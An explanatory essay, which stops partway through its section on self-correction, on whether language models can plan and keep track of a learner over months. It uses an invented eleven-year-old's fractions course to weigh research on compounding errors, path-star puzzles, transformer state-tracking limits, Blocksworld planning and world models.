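# Long-Horizon Planning and Context Tracking in Language Models, and What the Limits Mean for AI Tutors

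## What following a learner for months asks of a language model

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one student at a time, usually by setting problems and talking the student through them. Researchers began building "intelligent tutoring systems" in the late 1960s, and for decades they had to write the hints, feedback rules and subject knowledge by hand. Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, have greatly reduced this work. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, note that a developer can now build a fluent tutor from a single prompt, and that systems such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students.

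Besides explaining each problem well, a human tutor who sees the same child for a term has to remember what happened in earlier lessons, work out what the child can do now, and decide what to teach next. Researchers disagree about whether language models can do this over months, and the disagreement starts from how the models produce text.

### Thirty-six sessions on fractions

Ruth, an invented student, is eleven and behind in fractions. She works with an AI tutor three times a week for twelve weeks. Most of the 36 sessions are uneventful, but five matter later.

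| Session | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 (week 2) | Ruth adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and the bottoms, and gets 2/5. The tutor corrects the misconception, and by session 6 she adds such fractions properly. |
| 9 (week 3) | She turns mixed numbers into improper fractions (2¾ into 11/4) and gets nine out of ten right. The lessons move on to other things. |
| 20 (week 7) | The misconception from session 4 comes back, inside a word problem about a recipe. |
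| 22 (week 8) | She gets two mixed-number conversions wrong, after more than four weeks without practice. |
| 25 (week 9) | Her goal changes. She had been preparing for a school test on fractions; now she wants to sit an entrance exam that leans on ratio and percentages. |

Ruth's mistakes in sessions 20 and 22 look like ordinary slips to anyone meeting her for the first time. A tutor who knows about sessions 4 and 9 would treat one as an old misconception and the other as forgetting.

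### How a model reads and writes

A language model handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." into "The", "token", "izer", "rocks" and the full stop. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token. If each of Ruth's sessions runs to 6,000 tokens, or about 4,500 words, the whole course comes to 216,000 tokens, or about 162,000 words.

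A language model writes a reply one token at a time. It takes in all the tokens so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text. A model that works this way is called autoregressive. It can write a correction later, but it does not go back and change a token already written. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate working before it answers, and it produces that working in the same way.

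The context window is the text a model can read when it produces its next token. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. Nearly everything in a request takes up room in the window, including the developer's instructions, every earlier message, documents and images, as do the reply and any reasoning that comes before it.

Anthropic's current models have context windows of a million tokens, while some of its other models have windows of 200,000. Ruth's 216,000 tokens would fill about a fifth of the larger window. They would exceed the smaller one during session 34, in the last week of the course, or somewhat sooner once the instructions and reasoning are counted. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

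### Nothing carries over by itself

A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In ordinary use, these stay fixed once a company has put the model into service, so Ruth's tutor begins session 20 with the same weights it had in session 1. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that an agent that resolves a difficult request today "starts from zero" when the same request arrives tomorrow. They work for The Memory Company and test its own memory system, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but the model providers' manuals confirm this point.

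The same is true from one message to the next within a lesson. The conversation feels continuous because a program resends it with each new message. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state calls each request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time. In Anthropic's example, a user greets the model, gets a reply, and then asks a question about language models. The request containing the question also includes the greeting and the reply, because otherwise the model would have no record of them.

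Providers can do some of this bookkeeping. OpenAI offers conversation objects that last across sessions and devices. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores a thread on its servers, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it can't carry a Monday lesson over to Wednesday. The model also still has to process the stored text. When a developer chains responses together on OpenAI's service, the company bills every earlier token in the chain as input. A tutor that relied on complete transcripts would process 210,000 tokens of old lessons before each reply in session 36. Over twenty replies, that comes to 4.2 million tokens, nearly all of them repeats.

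The alternative is to select which information from past sessions to put back into the model's context. The system in *DeepTutor* (2026) starts each session by assembling a memory context from earlier interactions and excerpts of a learner profile. When the session ends, it saves a record to memory for later sessions.

There are exceptions to the rule that memory means text in the context, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts them out usefully. This survey distinguishes four places where an agent's experience can persist:

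- the context itself;
- the model's activations, meaning the intermediate numbers it computes while reading, which a system can save and reuse;
- an external store, such as a database or a set of notes;
- the weights, if something goes on updating them after deployment.

A tutor that stores Ruth's lessons in its weights could use them without rereading anything. According to the survey, though, such updates are expensive and hard to trace or delete afterwards, and repeated updates can erase things the model knew before. Saved activations work only with the model that produced them, and people cannot easily inspect or edit them. An external store avoids these problems, but its contents must still enter the context before a model can use them. So a tutor in ordinary use can remember Ruth only if the right text is put back into its context.

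### The inner loop and the outer loop

The right text depends on the decision the tutor has to make. In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006), VanLehn compared six tutoring systems for subjects ranging from school algebra to repairing aircraft electronics. He argued that, despite their different designs, they all behaved as if they ran two loops.

The outer loop runs once per task, which usually takes from several minutes to an hour. The inner loop runs once per step the student takes within a task. Suppose Ruth's task is 2¾ − 1½. She rewrites the numbers as 11/4 and 3/2, turns 3/2 into 6/4, and subtracts to get 5/4. After any of these steps, the inner loop may mark the step right or wrong, explain an error, or give a hint about the next one. It can also update the tutor's estimate of what she knows. When she finishes, the outer loop selects her next problem.

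VanLehn found four common ways for a tutoring system to choose the next task. The simplest systems show a menu and let the student choose. Others assign tasks in a fixed sequence. Under mastery learning, the tutor keeps assigning tasks from one unit until the student has mastered it. The most elaborate design, macroadaptation, keeps estimating how well the student knows each piece of knowledge and looks for a task to match, such as one that requires many pieces she has mastered and two she has not.

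All but the first need some record that survives from one session to the next, even if it is only a bookmark in a list. A learner model, which VanLehn calls by its traditional name, student model, is an explicit, updatable estimate of what a student knows, skill by skill. He also described a kind of tutoring, still uncommon in 2006, in which the tutor plans a whole sequence of tasks, starts on it, discovers halfway through that the student has a serious misconception, and revises the rest of the plan. Ruth's tutor needs to revise its plan in this way in session 20.

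Ten years later, VanLehn (2016), in *Regulative Loops, Step Loops and Task Loops*, recast both loops as versions of the same process, which repeatedly compares a student's performance with a standard and advises on how to close the gap. The older division is still more useful for judging chatbots. A model told to "teach Ruth fractions" clearly has something like an inner loop, because it responds to each thing she writes. It is much less clear whether it has an outer loop, because nothing in that instruction makes it choose Friday's problems from an estimate of what she could do on Wednesday.

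### Planning, execution, state tracking and memory

Suppose that in session 26, two days after Ruth changes her goal, the tutor gives her a page of routine fraction additions. This mistake could have any of four causes.

The tutor may have no trace of what she said in session 25, which is a failure of memory. It may have her message in its context but still treat the school test as her current aim. That is a failure of state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date account of a situation that changes step by step. It may know her new goal but draw up a poor route towards it. That is a failure of planning, which means deciding which steps to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Or it may have a sound plan to teach ratio today but drift back to additions anyway. That is a failure of execution, which means carrying out steps already decided.

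Ruth sees the same page of sums in every case, but the fixes have little in common. A better search of old transcripts will not help a tutor that already had the message but misjudged its importance.

A tutor needs execution mostly in the inner loop, where it has to get the arithmetic right, mark each step correctly and withhold the answer if the lesson calls for it. It needs planning mostly in the outer loop, where someone has to decide, for example, whether to teach mixed numbers before or after ratio, with nine sessions of new material to fit in before the exam. Both loops need memory and state tracking, the two abilities people most often confuse with each other.

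The difference is clearest in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026). The three Google DeepMind researchers distinguish looking up something that appeared earlier in the text from maintaining a state, which they write as *s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). The current state is a function of the previous state and the latest input. For Ruth, *s* would be what she currently knows and *x* her latest answer.

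Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. They asked a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number can satisfy. Its earlier answers were all in its context, so it could have played without a secret number by keeping track of the range those answers left open. Mozer and colleagues add that developers may have trained other models not to make this particular mistake, so the game is more useful for defining the problem than for measuring current systems.

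In teaching, the record of a student's answers can differ from her current state because students learn and forget. VanLehn defines mastery as the probability that a student will apply a piece of knowledge when she should. If Ruth's competence did not change, the tutor could estimate it by counting her correct answers. She got nine of ten conversions right by session 9 and neither of two in session 22, which gives nine out of twelve, or 75 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to what she can do in week 8, even though the tutor remembers every answer perfectly. VanLehn asks, "When should old evidence be ignored?" and leaves the question open. Knowledge tracing, which estimates mastery over time from a sequence of right and wrong answers, is one family of methods for answering it.

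Even a good estimate of mastery leaves out the reason for a mistake. *LongTutor* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on real records of primary-school mathematics, describes two similar cases. In one, a student solves hard problems on parallelograms, does no practice for eleven days and then fails an easy one. The diagnosis is forgetting, and the recommended response is to have the student try to recall the formula. In the other, a student works out correctly how many cuts divide a log into five pieces, but eleven days later cannot say how many flights of stairs lie between the first floor and the fifth. Both answers are four, for the same reason, but the student has not seen that the problems share a structure, so the tutor should point back to the log. A search of the history would return "right, then wrong after eleven days" in both cases, so the tutor still has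 to infer the cause of the mistake to choose the right response.

Mastery also doesn't cover everything a tutor has to keep up to date. Adak and colleagues point out that it does not include misconceptions, goals, confusion or engagement, so tracking mastery alone would miss three of the five events in Ruth's term. Their survey also suggests that few studies have tested the whole chain. Of 88 studies of language-model tutors, 20 modelled the learner's state explicitly, and 14 of those used the result to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine of the 14 also had an explicit teaching policy and measured an outcome for the learner or the task.

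### Three views and five questions

Researchers disagree about whether a language model could tutor Ruth for all twelve weeks. Some think next-token generation itself sets a hard limit on how far a model can plan or keep track of a changing situation. Others think written-out reasoning, self-correction and steadily improving reliability remove that limit. A third group thinks memory and planning should be kept outside the model, in data stores and programs that it uses.

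Researchers disagree on five questions. The first is whether small errors build up over a long task until it fails, or whether models notice and repair them. The second is whether current models can make plans or only carry out plans supplied to them. The third is whether models keep track of what a person said many turns or several sessions ago. The fourth is whether a model given the learner's history can use it to make a correct diagnosis and produce a suitable lesson. The fifth is whether any of this memory and planning changes how much students learn.

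## The view that one-token-at-a-time generation sets a hard limit

Researchers who think one-token-at-a-time generation sets a hard limit give four reasons: errors multiply as the text grows, training on finished answers can hide the hardest choice, a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and models recall plans instead of searching for them. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so an answer to one may not address the other three.

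### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the best-known of these arguments in his opening statement at New York University's debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). He has repeated it in lectures since. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, drew every possible sequence of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability *e* of stepping outside the smaller tree. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

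P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.01, the chance that a 100-token answer is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 200 tokens it is 13 per cent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens when *e* is 1 per cent, and about every 700 when it is 0.1 per cent. So a model with a tenth of the error rate can write ten times as much before it reaches the same risk.

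Suppose the tutor writes half of the 6,000 tokens in one of Ruth's sessions. It would need an *e* of about one in 4,300 to have an even chance of getting through the session without a fatal token, and about one in 156,000 to have the same chance over all 36 sessions. LeCun accepts that training lowers *e*. But in posts after the debate, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he wrote that training could never eliminate the problem, and that a real solution would have to make models non-autoregressive while keeping them fluent.

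The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one.

Independence means that the risk of an error at each token is the same whatever came before. LeCun's Harvard slide did not state this condition, but LeCun (2025) added "assuming independence of errors" to the same slide in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*. He had already called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Strictly, the argument requires only a weaker condition, that the risk of an error stays about the same from token to token when all earlier tokens are right. This is enough because the chance of a flawless answer is the product of the chances of getting each token right given that all earlier ones were right.

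In real text, the risk of error probably varies from token to token. When an AI tutor explains why 1/2 + 1/3 is not 2/5, a few tokens carry the mathematics and most of the others are grammar. If five tokens each have a 2 per cent risk of error and the rest have none, the explanation is correct about 90 per cent of the time, whether it has 100 tokens or 300.

The assumption about recovery matters more. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a process that can go off track and recover. If the process has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each token while on track, and a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each token while off track, the share of tokens at which it is on track settles at about 91 per cent as the text gets longer. The chance that it has never slipped still falls towards zero, but that number is much less interesting. A tutor that writes 2/5, notices the mistake and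 corrects it has failed only if an answer containing a corrected mistake counts as wrong. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no results, and LeCun's slides give no measured value of *e* either.

A mistake may also lead to more mistakes instead of being corrected. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum essay that disputes LeCun's conclusion, begins by quoting a supporter's fuller version of his argument. A model learns from text that people wrote, and it treats its own output as if a person had written that too. In a chess commentary, it may write that White has captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain mistakes like this, so the model is now continuing a kind of text it never saw in training. It treats the capture as fact and makes more mistakes.

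In this version, each error makes the next more likely, so errors are not independent. This is a well-known problem in training machines to copy an expert, because the expert's actions don't show how to recover after straying from the expert's path. Training on mistakes together with their corrections addresses the problem, but LeCun's supporter doubted that anyone could ever collect enough examples. That doubt made more sense when models learned mainly by imitating text than it does now that developers also train reasoning models on the models' own attempts.

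### A first choice that training can hide

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that a program that caught every mistake and made the model try again would rescue a model that has learned a good plan but makes mistakes carrying it out. LeCun's formula describes this kind of failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan are more worried about a model that never learned to plan, which a checking program could not rescue.

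They doubt that the usual training produces a perfect next-token predictor, but they don't regard writing one token at a time as a barrier in itself. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A perfect next-token predictor could therefore write anything a person could, including good plans.

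In that training, called teacher-forcing, the model sees a problem and the correct answer up to some point, and learns to predict the next token. It never has to continue from its own mistakes.

To show what can go wrong, Bachmann and Nagarajan invented a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one central point, like the arms of a star. An example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, has three:

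- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model gets the nine links in random order, not laid out as paths like this, along with the start (4) and the goal (7). It has to write 4, 8, 2, 7. The easy way is to work backwards, because only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and only 4 leads to 8.

During training, though, the model is given "4, 8" and can predict 2 by finding the link that begins with 8, without working out where the path leads. The same trick gives 7 after 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The trick fails only for the 8, the one real decision in the puzzle, because three links begin with 4.

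Once a model has learned the trick, it learns nothing more from the later tokens. The only training signal left is whether the first step is right or wrong. If finding that step takes a chain of four operations, with ten candidates for each, the model has 10,000 combinations to try and gets no credit for having three of the four right. The search gets exponentially harder as the path gets longer.

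Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three models: a small transformer (the design behind most current language models) with no earlier training; GPT-2 large, which had already learned from ordinary text; and Mamba, which has a different design. They trained each on 200,000 puzzles until it reproduced every training answer. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did no better than chance, solving about half when there were two paths and a fifth when there were five. When the researchers gave them a random first step, nearly every model followed that path to its end.

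Models asked for the path in reverse order, from goal to start, learned the puzzle, even those with no earlier training. Another experiment hid the correct answer during training, so that a model had to predict the whole path from the links alone. This was usually too hard to learn, but it worked on some of the easier puzzles. There the models also got the first step right, which is good evidence that the cheat had been stopping them from learning it.

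Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect something similar happens with stories. A novelist may need to decide a character's past before writing the opening conflict, though readers learn of it only later. A model trained on finished novels sees the conflict and the past first and then only has to predict a resolution that fits. The two researchers expect such a model to write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings, but they did not test this.

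Frydenlund reproduced the failure, but his results weakened the explanation. He asked small models to predict only the first step, which removed the later tokens they could predict by a shortcut, and they still failed. Success depended heavily on how the puzzle presented the graph. When he kept each path's links together and in order, and put the question before the graph, ordinary left-to-right models learned the task in all 11 training runs at every size from two paths to five. When the question came after the graph, the share of runs that succeeded fell from 100 per cent with two paths to 9 per cent with five.

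Frydenlund also gave models the same graph several times with different goals, to teach them to attend to the goal. With this help, a model that reads the links in both directions and then writes from left to right sometimes solved the shuffled version, even though it was trained with ordinary teacher-forcing. A larger model that both reads and fills in the answer without regard to order solved it in nearly every run. No standard left-to-right model ever solved it, although he proved that one could represent a solution. He expects the difficulty to carry over to other tasks that require a model to piece together a graph from shuffled links, but doubts that it applies much beyond them.

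So the puzzle shows a real failure of learning in small models, but not a limit on next-token training in general. It remains useful for tutoring because it shows that a model can be excellent at continuing a plan but no better than chance at choosing how to begin one. Average accuracy per token barely reflects this weakness.

### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Even a perfectly trained transformer does a limited amount of work before each token, because it passes its input through the same number of layers whether the question is short or long. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) studied what this limit rules out.

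Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the fifth. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 4 and 2. The ball is now in third place. A person follows it by updating the arrangement after every swap, which is the state-tracking pattern that Mozer and colleagues wrote as a formula. A team can do this faster by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows very slowly as swaps are added, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

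The formal version uses two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The circuits can get wider as the input grows, within a polynomial limit, and they use AND, OR and NOT gates plus threshold gates, which switch on when at least *k* of their inputs are on. In NC¹, which most theorists believe is a larger class, the circuits can also get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

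Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that transformers that store numbers with limited precision fall inside TC⁰. Following arbitrary rearrangements of five items is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which nobody has proved, no such transformer can follow the five cups through every possible sequence of swaps in a single pass.

Some state tracking is easier. If a light is off at first, you can tell whether it is on after a series of switch flips by checking whether the number of flips is odd. This shortcut keeps the problem inside TC⁰, but there is no known shortcut like it for the five cups.

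Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on sequences of such rearrangements and recorded how many layers each needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, and so did two designs of state-space model, a rival family whose inventors had hoped it would track state better. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every token, needed only one layer, whatever the length. The transformers also needed extra layers for a related problem that lies inside TC⁰, so difficulty can arise in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply.

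This worst-case result shows that a fixed transformer must fail on some sequence if there is no limit on sequence length. It does not establish how long that sequence must be, or how often the model fails on ordinary inputs. A model could correctly follow every sequence of up to 50 swaps and still fall under the theorem. Merrill and colleagues proved their result for chess games that list only the squares each piece leaves and enters, and they note that standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the board easier to follow. The theorem also covers only a single pass. A model that writes down the arrangement after each swap gets a new pass with every token, and separate theorems about written-out reasoning cover that case.

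For a tutor, it matters whether tracking a learner is more like tracking the cups or the switch. Merrill and colleagues note that adding up a list of numbers lies inside TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't rule out keeping a tally of Ruth's correct conversions, even one that gives her latest answers more weight. But it could apply to her lesson plan. If the plan has five topics and her mother keeps swapping the topics of two weeks, working out what comes on Friday is the cup problem with different labels. Nobody would make enough swaps in twelve weeks for the theorem to guarantee a mistake, though.

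Recurrent language models also write one token at a time, so the recurrent network's success shows that the limit comes from the transformer's fixed depth, not from autoregressive generation. Some of the same researchers have since tried to avoid this limit by changing the architecture. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent layers. They kept the remaining attention layers because recurrent layers have a bounded memory and are poor at looking up exact details.

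The hybrid matched the comparable transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. On a test using texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 against the transformer's 70.9 when both were adapted to long inputs by the same method, and 85.0 when it was adapted by a different method. These gains are useful but come from general benchmarks, and they don't show that a hybrid would keep better track of a pupil.

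### Plans that models recall

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, sees another problem with the fixed amount of work per token. Some yes-or-no questions in logic take a very long time to settle, and some have no procedure that is sure to settle them. A language model asked for an immediate yes or no takes no longer to answer these than easy ones. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that the model can't be reasoning its way to the answer. They think models do approximate retrieval, producing something close to the plans in their training data, adapted to the wording of the request, without checking whether the steps fit together.

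The thesis depends on the difference between knowing about planning and having a plan that works. Most people can say what a wedding involves, but it is harder to write a schedule in which the caterer arrives after the hall opens and nobody has to be in two places at once. Kambhampati and colleagues found that many claims of successful planning came from tasks where such conflicts hardly arose, or where a person fixed them by prompting the model again. Lesson plans are easy to misjudge in the same way. "Equivalent fractions, then addition, then mixed numbers" sounds sensible for nearly any eleven-year-old, but if it is wrong for Ruth, she will lose a few sessions before anyone notices.

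They tested the idea with Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The planner can't move a block that has another on top of it, so the order of moves matters. In a second version, they gave the objects and actions misleading names but kept the same logic. Conventional planning programs do equally well on both versions. Each model saw one worked example before each problem.

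| Model (2024) | Blocksworld solved | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 of 600 | 8 of 600 |
| GPT-4 | 206 of 600 | 26 of 600 |
| GPT-4o | 170 of 600 | 5 of 600 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 of 600 | 5 of 600 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76 of 600 | 15 of 600 |
| Gemini Pro | 68 of 600 | 2 of 500 |

Reasoning models have since scored far higher on both versions, so the table no longer shows what the best systems can do. It is still striking evidence about the models of 2024. Claude 3 Opus solved nearly half of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones, even though the same moves would have solved both.

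The drop shows that those models relied heavily on familiar words, but it doesn't quite show that retrieval was all they did. A person would also slow down and make more mistakes if they had to stack blocks using verbs that normally mean something else, so misleading names may disrupt a real but weak search. Retrieval is the simpler explanation for the near-total collapse, but it would not so easily explain a model that does equally well whatever the names are.

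Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that models could fix their plans by criticising them. They tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, and found it no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Asking it to check its own work made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. The researchers expected this from a model trained only on correct answers, but made an exception for one also trained on "corrections data". They also proposed having models suggest plans for outside programs to check, which is part of the case for keeping planning outside the model.

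### Planning with a learned world model

LeCun wants to replace this way of planning. His alternative centres on a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from the current state of the world and an imagined action. He said in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026) that a system with such a model can use it to plan. The system tries out sequences of actions in the model, compares the predicted outcomes with the goal, and carries out the sequence that comes closest. His design also includes rules that no plan may break.

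Long plans need more than one level. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top-level plan is to reach the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi. At each level, the traveler predicts only what that level requires, so he can set out without having planned every step of the trip.

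For Ruth's tutor, the state would be what she knows and the action would be the next lesson. After session 25 she has 11 sessions left. If each session could cover ratio, percentages or mixed numbers, there are 177,147 possible sequences, and a planner with a good model of Ruth could estimate how ready each sequence would leave her for the exam. A two-level planner could first decide how much ratio she needs to know by week 11, then choose problems to get her there. This would extend VanLehn's outer loop by choosing each lesson based on a prediction of what she should know after it.

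In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no search in a pure LLM". He accepts that some systems do search, by having a model write many candidate answers and a second network pick the best, but he says these are no longer pure language models. That concession narrows his claim considerably, so a product that contains a language model may not be subject to the limit.

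Another part of his case has little to do with tutoring. He argues that models trained to predict every detail do badly with video, where most details are unpredictable, so he trains networks to predict simplified representations of a scene. He grants that this is "not too much of a problem" in language, because a model can assign a probability to each of a finite number of words.

The demonstrations in his 2025 slides are also physical. One shows DINO-WM, a system that learns to predict how a scene will change and searches for actions that bring the predicted scene close to a target image. Its tasks include steering a point through a maze and manipulating a rope. The rope's position is visible after every action, whereas a tutor has to infer Ruth's knowledge of ratio from a few answers that may include lucky guesses.

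Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, repeat LeCun's argument about multiplying errors. They also invented a game with written rules and turned the rules into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator, where they could see the exact state of the game, won about 79 per cent of their games, while language models working from text won about 11 per cent and often made illegal moves or lost track of the position.

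The gap is large but hard to interpret, because the winning agents had both practised the game and had access to its state. Alaswad and colleagues call it a proof of concept. A fairer test would give a language model the exact state too, to show how much of the gap came from losing track and how much from poor planning. It also wouldn't be possible to compile a simulator of Ruth from a page of rules.

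### What a tutor should get wrong

If errors multiply as LeCun says, the tutor should be more likely to go wrong when it writes at length without interruption. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent per token, a 50-token hint would be free of errors 95 per cent of the time, but an unbroken 1,000-token lesson only 37 per cent of the time. Mistakes should lead to more mistakes within a session, and a new session that leaves out the old text should start without them. Frequent replies from Ruth may also help, because the context would then include text the model didn't write. A tutor that finds and fixes its own mistakes over long lessons would be evidence against LeCun's argument.

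According to the path-star argument, a plan fails at its start, so a short plan is no safer than a long one. When Ruth changes her goal in session 25, the tutor would probably be able to continue any course of lessons smoothly but choose the wrong one. It might start with more fraction addition and move on to decimals, with each lesson following naturally from the last, but not reach ratio in time for her entrance exam. Running the tutor again would produce another fluent plan with another arbitrary start. The tutor would probably do better if it first wrote down what the exam requires and worked backwards to what Ruth can do now.

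The TC⁰ result predicts a narrower problem, with long chains of changes that a tutor must resolve in one go, such as a lesson plan reordered dozens of times. A tutor that writes out the current plan after each change should avoid this problem. The theorem gives no reason to expect trouble with counting Ruth's right answers, or with remembering that she has a new goal, since a single replacement is easy to track. If the tutor forgets the entrance exam after one mention, something else is the cause.

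If models only retrieve plans, the tutor should look best with ordinary pupils. Its training data will have included many courses on fractions, and a recalled plan may work well for a child who fits one of them. By week 9 Ruth fits less well, but a tutor that only retrieves plans would still give her much the same plan as a child with the same exam ahead and none of her history with fractions. A simple test would be to give the tutor both children's records and compare the plans.

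## The view that reasoning and self-correction remove the limit

The four arguments describe a model that answers immediately and can't revise anything, which was a fair description of chatbots in 2023. A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, during which it can abandon one method, try another and check the result. Its developers also train it on its own attempts and reward those that end in a right answer, so it gets practice at continuing from its own mistakes. People who hold the second view mostly accept the mathematics behind the four arguments but think it describes a different system from the one that would teach Ruth.

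### A few tokens carry most of the risk

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, replace LeCun's single error rate with two. Key tokens depend on something far back in the text or on general knowledge, such as a factual claim or the point where an argument turns. The others mostly follow from grammar and the words just before them. If an answer of *n* tokens has *k* key tokens, with error rates *e*₁ for key tokens and *e*₂ for the rest, then

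P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*₁)ᵏ × (1 − *e*₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the tutor writes Ruth a 1,000-token explanation with 20 key tokens, and the error rate is 1 per cent for each key token (*e*₁) and 0.001 per cent for each of the others (*e*₂). The key tokens are all correct 82 per cent of the time and the others are all correct 99 per cent of the time, so the whole explanation is correct 81 per cent of the time. If every token had a 1 per cent error rate, only one explanation in about 23,000 would be correct.

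That comparison flatters the two-rate model. The average error rate in the example is only 0.021 per cent per token, and LeCun's formula with that rate also gives 81 per cent. At a fixed length, dividing the tokens into two groups changes almost nothing. It matters when the text gets longer, because the result then depends on how fast key tokens accumulate. With the same error rates, a text ten times as long could turn out very differently:

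| How key tokens grow with length | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance that all tokens are right |
|---|---|---|
| They stop at 20 | 20 | 74% |
| With the logarithm | 27 | 69% |
| With the square root | 63 | 48% |
| In proportion | 200 | 12% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect one of the first three patterns because they think even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions. Their evidence doesn't establish this. In the most direct measurement they cite, about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If that share stays the same in longer texts, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the decay is still exponential, only slower. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and both error rates on one benchmark. In tutoring, each session brings new answers to mark, so the number of key tokens probably grows with the number of sessions.

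They also point out that reasoning errors tend to differ between attempts, so software can run a model several times and take the most common answer. This would catch many slips in arithmetic. It wouldn't help if the tutor had no record of session 4, because every attempt would treat Ruth's 2/5 in session 20 as a new mistake.

Separate evidence suggests that some tokens matter much more than others. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-8B solve problems from an American mathematics competition, and measured how widely it spread its probability at each of more than a million tokens. At about half of them, nearly all the probability went to one choice. The most uncertain fifth included words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards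 successful attempts, to only that fifth. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when trained on every token, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 competition than with training on every token.

A token can be uncertain without being risky, though. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of high-uncertainty tokens are involved in planning, and that many affect only the phrasing. Wang and colleagues also improved scores by making token choice somewhat more random where the model was uncertain. So their 20 per cent is not an estimate of *k*.

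### Catching a mistake after making it

LeCun's formula also counts a corrected mistake as a failure. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reached the right answer even though another model judged their reasoning to have at least one flaw. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, reasoning models recovered in 40.8 per cent of flawed attempts and ordinary models in 17.8 per cent. On the logic questions of LogiQA2, ordinary models recovered in 24.5 per cent and reasoning models in 11.1 per cent.

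So models can recover, but these small ones usually didn't. Nyandwi and colleagues had one reasoning model attempt each problem eight times. When the model corrected itself, it was right 27 percentage points more often than in its other attempts at the same problem.

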